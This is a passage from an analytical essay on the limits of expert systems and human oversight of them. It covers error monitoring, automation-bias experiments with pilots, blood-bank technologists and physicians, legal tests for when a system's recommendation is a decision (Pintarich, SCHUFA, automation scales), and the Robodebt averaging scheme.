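The score rises to 381 out of 400, or 95 per cent. But if all three new failures involve patients with failing kidneys, the statement needs a new exclusion. A supplier that reported only the percentage would hide this. The supplier also needs to add new cases from time to time, because developers who keep correcting a program against the same 400 will end up fitting it to those cases.

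Rerunning old cases can't reveal that the patients or the bacteria have changed, so the hospital also has to check recent ones. If a specialist reviews 50 random cases each quarter and the program's error rate is 7 per cent, she should find three or four errors. She would find eight or more by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the hospital might investigate whenever she does. If growing drug resistance then pushes the error rate to 15 per cent, a sample of 50 will contain eight or more errors only 48 per cent of the time. There is about a 27 per cent chance that she will find fewer than eight in both of the next two samples, even though the program has been making twice as many mistakes for six months. A hospital that can't accept this has to review more cases or do so more often.

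Since people may stop doing these reviews, the statement needs an expiry date, just as a permitted-use list does. The interval depends on how fast the facts change. Resistance figures might need renewing every year, while an entry about a drug's interaction with potassium could last much longer. Changes at the hospital, such as a new laboratory or the opening of a children's ward, should also make an entry expire early. An expiry date in a document is easy to overlook, so the program could withhold advice once the date has passed. It should warn the hospital a month or so beforehand, because an overdue review could otherwise leave physicians without the program during a night shift.

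HTI-1's headings on maintenance and updates gave American hospitals some help with this. HTI-5 also ends the annual reviews that went with them, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The Regulatory Review had recommended that ONC instead require attributes in a versioned, machine-readable form. A hospital's computer could then compare the version in use with the version in the statement and raise an alert if they differed. Suppliers can still offer this voluntarily, and hospitals could ask for it in contracts at little expense.

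The last part of maintenance is a log of cases that fell outside the domain. Each entry should record the date, the version, the facts of the case, the program's advice, what the user did instead and how the case turned out. It should also name the item in the statement that covers the case, or say "none" if there isn't one. If there is repeated trouble with an exclusion already in the statement, people aren't reading it or the input check isn't working. A run of entries marked "none" means the statement is incomplete. National Law Review lists support for users' feedback on hand-written rules among the requirements that ONC kept for certified health-record software in the United States, so many hospitals already have a starting point for such a log.

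Records of this kind can reveal things that suppliers would not advertise. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and that the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians thus approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI may have passed some of these on because it lacked information, so the figure is not an error rate. But anyone writing a statement of the system's limits would want to know what the requests approved only by clinicians had in common.

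A log contains only the cases that somebody noticed. If physicians catch one in ten bad recommendations, a log with ten entries represents a hundred errors. An empty log may mean either that the program is sound or that nobody is checking it.

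## Whether overseers notice errors outside the system's domain

Researchers can measure how many errors overseers miss by giving them some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many they accept. A group at Ohio State University did this in the 1990s with airline pilots and blood-bank technologists. Later trials have mostly tested physicians and nurses using machine-learning systems.

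### Thirty pilots and a poor suggestion

An airline crew often has to change its route in the air because of storms, traffic or a closed airport. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested different ways for a computer to help. Their program, the Flight-Planning Test Bed, showed routes and weather on a map of the United States and calculated the fuel and arrival time for each route. They recruited 30 pilots from eight airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and randomly gave ten pilots each of three designs:

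- Sketching only. The pilot clicked on one navigation point after another to draw a route, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and times.
- Suggestions on request. The pilot could also set the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- Automatic suggestions. The pilot had all the same tools, but the computer began by showing a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

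Each pilot trained for about an hour and a half and then worked through the same four flights, thinking aloud.

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was outside the program's competence because the program planned as if forecasts were certain. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. When told to avoid all turbulence and rain, the program proposed an eastern route that ran between two severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two might have merged. A western route was safer, although it passed through some moderate turbulence towards the end.

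| Design | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route, of 10 | Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 | 5 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic suggestions | 4 | 9 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA-hosted report of the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, puts the result more strikingly: one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The counts were four pilots and one, and if the two designs were equally risky, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in ten. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, drew on 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. They concluded that a suggestion shown early in someone's own evaluation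 can significantly affect how that person sees the situation and weighs the alternatives.

The think-aloud records are more informative than the ratio. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, so those who accepted the eastern route had not simply followed the computer. One of them compared the computer's suggestion with the original route before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of it, and rejected it for that reason alone. With no other route in mind, he went back to the computer's. Several others did much the same. They judged the western route strictly but gave little thought to whether the forecast around the eastern one might be wrong.

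Afterwards this pilot said he would prefer the western route. So did the one pilot in the sketching group who had chosen the eastern route without any suggestion. The second pilot had picked each leg by looking only at the storms nearest to it, and never compared the two directions as a whole.

This is a problem for anyone who relies mainly on a qualified person to catch errors. Experienced pilots know that storms don't always follow the forecast, whereas a physician might never have heard of a rare drug interaction. The pilots were qualified to catch this error and had the means to do so, yet four in ten accepted it when the computer made the first suggestion.

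### What the other flights add

On the first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, the design seems to have affected the pilots' thinking. All 30 went north of a line of storms. Of the 20 who could get a suggestion from the computer, 18 took its route, which was reasonable but passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed further north. This difference was statistically significant.

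Layton and colleagues trace this difference to a single point on the map. A pilot sketching his own route had to choose the next leg there, so he zoomed in and saw that one option ran close to the predicted storm. This led him to ask what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Pilots shown a finished route did not have to make that choice, and nearly all of them looked at the route on the national map and thought it seemed fine.

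The researchers had not expected this difference. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not noticed that the prediction applied to the first flight. They admit they overlooked the uncertainty in the weather much as their subjects did.

Taking the suggestion away also led some pilots to choose worse routes. On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel, while 19 of the other 20 pilots went north. Three sketchers had never opened the wind map. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher avoided the computer's error but went all the way round the storms to the east, using 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed.

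On the last flight, pilots had to choose between a slightly quicker route to the north of a storm near Dallas and a more cautious one to the south. They disagreed, and Layton and colleagues say there was no objective way to decide who was right. An overseer who departs from the computer's advice hasn't necessarily caught an error.

They reject "overreliance" as an explanation because it doesn't tell a designer what to change. They suggest that the computer show its best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to compare them, and that it warn about any route too close to a developing storm or withhold it. They add that pilots might then fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one. They did not test these changes in the study.

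The test bed searched for routes rather than applying a specialist's if-then rules, so it is not an expert system in the narrow sense. But the effect came from when the pilot saw an answer, and the designer of a rule-based system also has to decide when to show one. A trace of rules probably wouldn't have helped the four pilots. It might have read "no turbulence forecast, no rain forecast, shortest route that satisfies both", and every line would have been true. The note "assumes that storms move exactly as forecast" beside the route would have been more likely to help.

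### Criticising the technologist's work

The blood-bank studies did use expert systems. Before a transfusion, a technologist may have to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood, because some attack donated red cells. The technologist tests the blood against sample cells with known surface markers and uses the pattern of reactions to rule out antibodies.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, a 1990s article that its journal posted online in 2020) describes a pilot study that compared two designs with 32 certified technologists. In the first, the computer completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. In the second, the technologist did all the work while the computer monitored it and pointed out mistakes. Technologists made 29 per cent more errors with the first design. This is a relative difference,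 so it could mean 18 errors instead of 14, and a pilot study of this size cannot estimate it precisely.

The second design is a critiquing system. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines this as software that takes a problem and the user's partial or final solution, and returns a critique of that solution. Its introduction to the subject recommends critiquing systems for fields where designers cannot practically encode all the knowledge, since a critiquing system can work with just part of it.

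The group then compared technologists using its critic, the Antibody Identification Assistant, with technologists who had no computer support. Both groups solved four cases, one of which the program's knowledge did not fully cover. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, report a much lower overall rate of misdiagnosis with the critic, a difference that would arise by chance less than five times in a million. With the critic, misdiagnoses disappeared in three of the four cases.

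They found only a "trend" towards better results on the case beyond the program's competence, which is weak evidence that a critic helps outside its domain. The result is still encouraging, because the danger in such cases is that users do worse with the program than they would alone, and there was no sign of that.

Guerlain and colleagues attribute the benefit to having the person work through the case first. The computer can then look for errors in the person's reasoning, and the person has something to judge the computer's reasoning against. Used as an adviser, the digoxin program with no rule about the kidneys recommends the standard dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and a tired physician may accept it. Used as a critic, it responds only after she enters a dose. If she has reduced the dose for the kidneys, the program flags it as low, and she knows at once why the warning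 is wrong. If she forgot the kidneys and entered the standard dose, the program gives no warning. She is then no better off than without it, and perhaps slightly worse off if she takes the lack of a warning for approval.

The main drawback of critiquing is that it saves no labour. It also requires a user who can attempt the task, so a critiquing system would suit the infectious-disease fellow in MYCIN's trial better than the medical student. An organisation that bought a system to replace expertise it lacks will get less from a critic than one that wants to reduce its experts' mistakes.

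Wrong antibody identifications seem to be rarer in ordinary blood-bank work than in experiments. *Procedural errors in antibody identification*, which the same journal posted a month later, notes that both students and working technologists made errors in experiments, sometimes naming the wrong antibody. It also reports a review of a year of routine work in a laboratory, which found 41 departures from procedure in 1,057 analyses (3.88 per cent) and no wrong identifications. The true rate of wrong identifications there is therefore probably below about 0.3 per cent. Presumably the experimental cases were harder than most routine ones, or the laboratory had safeguards that the experiments left out.

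### Later trials with wrong advice

Prescribing advice is more like most expert systems than flight planning is. Goddard studied it in her doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012). She and two colleagues published an experiment in 2014 in which 26 British general practitioners chose a prescription for each of 20 invented patients, saw simulated advice, some of it wrong, and could then change their answers. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 13 per cent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in about 5 per cent, so the advice helped overall. Less experienced doctors changed their answers more often.

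Training is the remedy organisations most readily choose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for the others. Because the errors affected only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the overall 12-point difference.

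All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but the physicians still missed many errors after 20 hours of instruction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study of nurses and nursing students whose AI tool predicted which patients would need urgent care. It similarly reports that good AI performance and brief training are not enough to make such a system safe. The researchers want organisations to evaluate people and algorithms together, with the technology performing well, moderately and badly.

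Explanations only sometimes help overseers notice a system's errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 American hospital clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One version overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map laid over the chest X-ray, accuracy fell by about 9 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

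This finding applies poorly to rule-based systems. A heat map shows where in an image a model found its evidence, but a clinician has to guess what that means. An expert system with the same fault would display something like "patient is 80 or over, so pneumonia", which most clinicians would reject immediately. The trial therefore gives reason to doubt heat maps rather than rule traces. However, a trace doesn't help when the fault is a missing rule, which is the case for most errors outside a system's domain.

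Designers can also show how confident the system is. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people recruited online to predict, with a model's help, whether a person's income exceeded a certain level. Showing the model's confidence led them to trust it more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't, but their final answers were no more accurate. They knew little that the model didn't, so when they doubted it, their own predictions were no better. Professionals might do better. The more serious problem for an expert system is that it may show high confidence in cases it isn't competent to handle, as with MYCIN and the cholera patient.

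How overseers handle their own doubts may matter as much as the information on the screen. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes experiments in which 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians diagnosed cases with an AI system that gave both correct and incorrect advice. From think-aloud records and interviews, the researchers identified five patterns of decision-making, which differed in how physicians monitored and controlled their own reasoning while they assessed the advice. This fits the San Antonio flight, where the pilots looked at a lot of information but did not notice that they were testing one route more strictly than the other.

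Most of these trials give one person a written case. Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* that diagnosis in anaesthesia and emergency care is often a joint effort. A colleague may catch what the overseer misses, or may assume that the overseer has already checked. Wolf and colleagues ran their experiment in a full-scale simulation of an operating theatre.

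### What an accepted error rate looks like

An organisation that uses an expert system can estimate how many out-of-domain errors will take effect by combining its overseers' catch rate with facts about its own cases. Suppose a hospital's program receives 1,000 cases, 20 per cent of them fall outside its domain of competence, and it gets 70 per cent of those 200 wrong. If overseers catch half of the 140 errors, the other 70 take effect. So 7 per cent of all cases end in an accepted error (.20 × .70 × .50 = .07), although a competent professional reviewed every one. Errors inside the domain would add to this total.

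| Change | Wrong answers reaching an overseer | Accepted errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 70 |
| Overseers catch three-quarters | 140 | 35 |
| An input check turns away half of the outside cases | 70 | 35 |
| An input check turns away 90 per cent of them | 14 | 7 |

An input check like the one for the pump adviser can therefore reduce uncaught errors more than a large improvement in vigilance can, provided that it recognises most cases outside the system's domain. Somebody then has to handle the cases it rejects. The last two rows assume that overseers still catch half of the errors. They may catch a smaller share when errors become rare, but even if they caught 20 per cent, only about 11 of the 14 errors would get through.

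The catch rate is the least certain number in the calculation. It comes from ten pilots with automatic suggestions, six of whom avoided the poor route. With so few pilots, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent, so the number of accepted errors in this example could be anywhere from 17 to 103.

Any assessment of oversight must also count the correct answers that overseers reject. If every answer inside the domain is right, the program gives 860 correct answers. Overseers who change more than 70 of these (about 8 per cent) to wrong ones do more harm than good. An overseer who rejects a bad answer must also find a better one, which the pilot who flew right round the storms failed to do.

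Experiments may overstate how often people catch errors, because they contain so many. One of the four flights had a poor suggestion, as did three of the six cases in the Pakistani trial. Someone who sees a wrong answer every few minutes stays more alert than someone who sees one a month. Simulations could also understate the catch rate, because they put nobody in danger and pilots might look harder at a real storm.

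### Whether oversight can work at all

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for people to supervise algorithms. He argues from experimental evidence that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. He also argues that the policies do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who is supposed to correct it.

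Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision at all, and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public and its representatives would then review both before giving approval.

The experiments here don't support the strongest version of his first claim. Most pilots avoided the poor route under every design, the general practitioners gained more from advice than they lost, and the blood-bank critic produced a large improvement. But the experiments do support his demand for evidence. Layton and colleagues had studied flight planning closely before they built the test bed, yet they did not foresee how their designs would affect pilots on the first flight. An agency that merely asserts that its staff will catch errors has less evidence than they had.

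*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough causal power to change what the system does or its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A hospital can use the list to find arrangements that cannot work, such as that of the pharmacist with 200 warnings a shift, who has the authority to stop an order but no time to learn whether she should.

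The San Antonio pilots are a harder test of the four conditions. They could choose any route, the current weather, forecast and turbulence reports were a click or two away, and nothing suggests that they were careless or wanted a bad outcome. If they met all four, the conditions are not enough, because four in ten pilots in the automatic group still accepted the poor route. The alternative is to read "access" more strictly, as requiring that the overseer actually consider the relevant facts, not just have them available. Some pilots planned the start of the flight from the forecast map when they needed the current one, apparently without realising which they were looking at. On the stricter reading, a screen that allows this mistake does not give pilots access to the relevant facts.

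The stricter reading is more useful because it makes the screen layout and the order of the work part of the oversight. It also means that nobody can confirm the conditions by reading a job description. A hospital has to test physicians on past cases that include wrong recommendations, and it needs many of them. With 20 wrong recommendations, a measured catch rate of 50 per cent is uncertain by about 22 points either way, compared with about 10 points with 100. Physicians can divide the 100 among themselves, but if a few people judge many each, the result reflects those people more than the staff as a whole.

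The same test can compare designs. One group of physicians could see the program's answer first, and another could enter their own before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried several such measures on people recruited online, including one that made them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants accepted wrong advice less often under these measures than when they were simply shown explanations, but they liked the most effective measures least. A hospital that adopts one should expect complaints and check some months later whether physicians are still entering a considered answer or just typing anything to get to the recommendation.

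## When a recommendation counts as a decision

If physicians enter arbitrary data just to reach a program's recommendation, the program is advisory in name only. When its recommendations determine the decision in nearly every case, the hospital needs the same tests and input checks as for a program that acts alone.

A system is advisory only if a person has the authority, information and time to refuse its recommendation. Three common tests for this can easily give different results for the same system. Under the authority test, the decision-maker is whoever has the legal power to decide. The influence test depends on how far the system's output determines the result. The intervention test depends on whether a person can stop or change the output before it takes effect.

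### Decisions with and without discretion

The authority test has its fullest history in Australia, where the Administrative Review Council (ARC), which advised the federal government on administrative law, reported on expert systems in 2004. McMillan (2007), then Commonwealth Ombudsman, lists in *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* some of the systems that agencies used or planned to use to set welfare payments, choose which imports to inspect and rank defence officers for promotion. According to CIO Australia's *Government review finds humans better experts than software*, the welfare agency Centrelink alone carried out 4,402,527 reviews of eligibility and entitlement in the 2003 financial year.

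Agencies had good reasons for automating. McMillan describes a program that took veterans' affairs staff through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules. The department estimated that 30 per cent fewer officers were deciding 30 per cent more claims, or about 86 per cent more per officer.

ARC set out 27 principles for such systems, based on five values: lawfulness, fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. The most important principle here is that systems should generally make decisions themselves, rather than help someone make them, only when no discretion is involved. ARC also thought that a system helping an officer exercise discretion should not steer the officer towards a particular outcome. This is very strict, since it would rule out most recommendations in discretionary matters.

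The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide that builds on ARC's report, explains how to recognise discretion. The law may offer several options, provide that an official "may" do something, or set a broad standard such as "fit and proper person". The official then decides how much weight to give each factor, so the outcome doesn't follow from the facts alone.

One law can contain both kinds of decision. The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021) considers a payment that depends on age, place of residence and need. A program can check age and residence, and can rank applicants by need using their income, assets and dependants. But the official must still assess the ranking herself, consider what it leaves out, and decide how much each factor counts.

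Lawyers say that an official "fetters" a discretion by applying fixed criteria without considering the merits of the individual case. This concern is similar to the argument that nobody can list every exception in advance. CIO Australia quotes a welfare-rights group that went further than ARC and considered rule-based systems inappropriate for any administrative decision, because of "the infinite variety of the human condition". That objection seems too strong for a payment formula that Parliament has already written down.

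### Who decides when the law lets a program decide

The 2025 guide keeps ARC's distinction but treats the law as unsettled. Courts haven't yet made clear whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, so the Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate any discretion until they have independent external legal advice. Where legislation allows a program to decide, he wants the legislation to name a position with ultimate responsibility, such as the head of the department.

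The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, now requires express legislative authority for a system that itself makes a decision under legislation (*Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, 2026). The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counts 46 pieces of primary legislation that already give such authority.

Under the Migration Act, the Minister may arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions, which the law then treats as the Minister's own (Hogan-Doran, *Computer says “no”*, 2017). An applicant therefore knows whom to take to court, but the Minister has probably never heard of the case, and the rule is no evidence that a person considered the application. Hogan-Doran also raises a harder question, which she takes from Justice Melissa Perry. If a program settles some elements of a decision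 and an official settles the rest, it isn't clear whether the program's part is a separate decision.

The federal government has since proposed going beyond ARC's limit. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a 2026 bill on disability support that would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including discretionary ones. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that automated decisions would be harder to review.

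A private member's bill would instead require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome and allow officials to override that outcome, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards. In early November 2026, Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reported that the bill was still before the lower house and that the government had given no date for its own draft framework.

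### A tax letter that nobody decided to send

A letter from a government agency may turn out not to contain a decision. In 2014, an officer of the Australian Taxation Office entered details into a template system, which produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and described this as including the interest on his debt. He paid, but the tax office later demanded several hundred thousand dollars in further interest. It explained that the officer had not read the letter before it went out and had never decided to waive the interest.

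A majority of the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no one had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest.

Justice Kerr dissented because he thought that automated systems were making it outdated to expect a human mental process behind every decision, and that the law had to adapt. Huggins (2021) cites his dissent in a law journal article on automated decisions.

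The majority's reasoning is appealing in the case of a misprint, since an agency should not lose a large sum to a typing error, but it is much less appealing from Pintarich's position, because he could not have known what the officer was thinking. If the same reasoning applied to every automated output, an agency could disown its program's mistakes after people had acted on them. Provisions like the one in the Migration Act avoid this problem by attributing the program's output to a person. Without such a provision, an output can affect someone without being a decision in law.

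### When a bank relies on somebody else's score

European law comes closer to an influence test. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

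In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. SCHUFA knew, but wouldn't have to explain to her a decision it hadn't made. Treating the score as a decision closes this gap. It also makes the scoring unlawful unless an exception applies, and the Court left it to the German court to determine whether German law provided one.

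SCHUFA's scores are statistical, but the ruling depends on how the lender uses them, so it should apply equally to a score from hand-written rules. That focus on use makes the ruling a better guide to practice than the authority test. A supplier can't make an expert system advisory just by leaving the last step to a customer who always follows the system's recommendation.

The Court gave no figure for "strongly", and agreement between score and outcome is an imperfect measure of the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. The score may have determined all those refusals, or staff might have refused 95 of the same people after reading their files without the score. In the second case, the score changed only three outcomes.

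An organisation can test whether a program's recommendations are deciding cases by hiding them from officers in a random sample. If officers who see the recommendation follow it in 98 cases out of 100, and officers who don't see it reach the same answer in 80 out of 100, then seeing it has raised agreement by 18 percentage points, give or take about 8 with samples of this size. Some of the increase may be an improvement, because the program may be right where the officers would have been wrong, but the recommendation is still deciding cases that people would have decided differently.

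The influence test is hard for suppliers to apply because the same program's score can count as a decision at one bank and a recommendation at another. A supplier that sells only the score may not know which. To find out, it would have to ask its customers how often they depart from the score, or require them by contract to report it.

From 10 December 2026, Australia will apply a version of this test to disclosure. Organisations under its Privacy Act will have to describe in their privacy policies certain decisions that significantly affect people, whether a program makes the decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on the meaning of this phrase in its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), which includes a hypothetical borderline case of generative AI with human oversight.

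### Who acts if nobody does anything

Engineers approached the question by studying how people control machines. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a scale of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The version engineers usually cite has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The person decides and acts alone. |
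| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when the computer itself determines that it should |
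| 10 | Acts without involving the person at all |

The most important boundary for an organisation using an expert system is between levels 5 and 6, though the screens at the two levels might differ only in whether a button is labelled "Approve" or "Stop". Suppose a clerk receives 100 recommendations in a day and has time to read 60. At level 5, the other 40 wait for approval, and somebody will complain about the backlog. At level 6, they take effect unread, and everything seems to be running smoothly.

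A single number for the level of automation may not show where the person is involved. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split a task into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. With MYCIN, the physician supplied the information, the program analysed it and recommended a drug, and the physician chose and prescribed. The researchers were fairly comfortable with heavy automation of the first two stages if it was reliable, but more cautious about automating the choice of action where a mistake could have serious consequences.

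Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool for aged care shows why it matters which stage of a decision people control. Human assessors collect information about an older person's needs, and the tool then classifies the person for funding. iTnews reports that assessors could not override the classification, and that many people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened received a lower level of support. The tool therefore decided the classification, even though a professional conducted the assessment.

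After the tool became mandatory in November 2025, the department received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's classifications. The tool's error rate can't be calculated from this figure, because iTnews doesn't give the number of classifications, and frail people may not ask for a review. The Senate has passed a bill that would require such tools to "support, not replace" the assessors' judgement, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported on it.

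Aviation has a more recent scale. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out six categories and the authority the human user keeps in each.

| EASA level | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to choose a decision or action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the user's direction | Full |
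| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing the task with the user | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user steps in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA is more explicit than Sheridan and Verplank about how the user's authority diminishes. At its level 3A, the user steps in only when alerted, and so relies on the system or a separate monitor to detect problems. This is especially relevant to expert systems, which often give no sign that they are outside their domain. An organisation that plans to supervise one this way therefore needs an independent input check to raise the alert.

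The intervention test also has a weakness, which is that a person may be able to intervene for years and never do so. The NSW Ombudsman calls the gradual result "creeping control" and gives several reasons for it besides the tendency, found in experiments, to accept bad advice. An official is unlikely to answer personally for accepting a wrong output, but probably will for wrongly overruling the machine. Accepting the output is also less work. Questioning it is harder still if senior managers spent a lot of public money on the system and praised it in public.

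### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, began in 2015 and used a simple rule. Centrelink compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax office records. When the two didn't match and the person did not supply pay records, the program spread the annual figure evenly over the period of work and calculated a debt from the result.

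For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. If the tax record covers the whole year, the program divides her A$26,000 by 26 and counts A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no pay.

To see what this does to her benefits, suppose that the full payment is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150. (The real rules were more complicated.)

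1. She was entitled to the full A$600 in each of the 13 fortnights, and received it.
2. With an income of A$1,000, the payment would fall by .50 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425, to A$175.
3. The program concludes that she received A$425 too much in each fortnight, and calculates a debt of 13 × 425 = A$5,525.

She owes nothing. The next table compares her with two other people who earned the same annual amount but claimed benefits all year and reported their pay correctly.

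| Pay pattern | Correct total benefit | Total using averaged income | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 every fortnight | A$4,550 | A$4,550 | None |
| A$800 and A$1,200 in alternate fortnights | A$4,550 | A$4,550 | None |
| A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing; benefits claimed only while unpaid | A$7,800 | A$2,275 | A$5,525 |

Averaging gives the correct result for someone with steady pay. It also works for someone whose pay alternates, provided that the program sets underpayments against overpayments, because each dollar of pay between A$150 and A$1,350, where the payment reaches zero, reduces the benefit by 50 cents. It fails when pay falls outside that range or when someone claims for only part of the year. For this invented benefit, a designer could have described averaging's domain of competence in two lines, and a program could have partly checked it. People who move in and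 out of work are the most likely to fall outside that domain, and they are also among the most likely to need benefits.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch was mainly a lead for a Centrelink officer, who could contact the person and obtain pay records from the employer before working out whether there was a debt. The online system introduced in 2016 shifted this work to recipients, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation reported that the department had previously carried out about 20,000 reviews a year and planned about 783,000 for 2016–17. Officers could not have investigated 39 times as many cases in the same way.

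ARC's distinction between decisions with and without discretion would not have been enough to prevent this. A benefit rate follows from a formula, and ARC considered such decisions suitable for automation. Social security law had also allowed computer programs to make decisions since 2001. The mistake came earlier, in treating an annual average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. An official weighing the evidence might have noticed that the woman had lost her job, but the designers had already decided, for everybody, that the average was proof enough. ARC's broader requirements of lawfulness and rationality did cover the problem, but an agency that checked only whether a decision involved discretion would have missed it.

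The program's output more clearly counts as a decision under the other two tests. For people who didn't respond, the output set the debt, so its influence was almost total. The debt also took effect unless somebody objected, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the person expected to object was the one accused of owing money. She was not a useful overseer, because she might not have received the letter or understood that the program had averaged her income.

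In November 2019, the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt calculated this way against Deanna Amato was invalid. By then the scheme had produced false debts for hundreds of thousands of people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was unlawful. Its recommendations, as set out by the Attorney-General's Department, include a consistent legal framework for automation and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them. An outside expert who saw the averaging rule could have found the fault by working through one example like that of the woman above.

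### Questions for classifying a system

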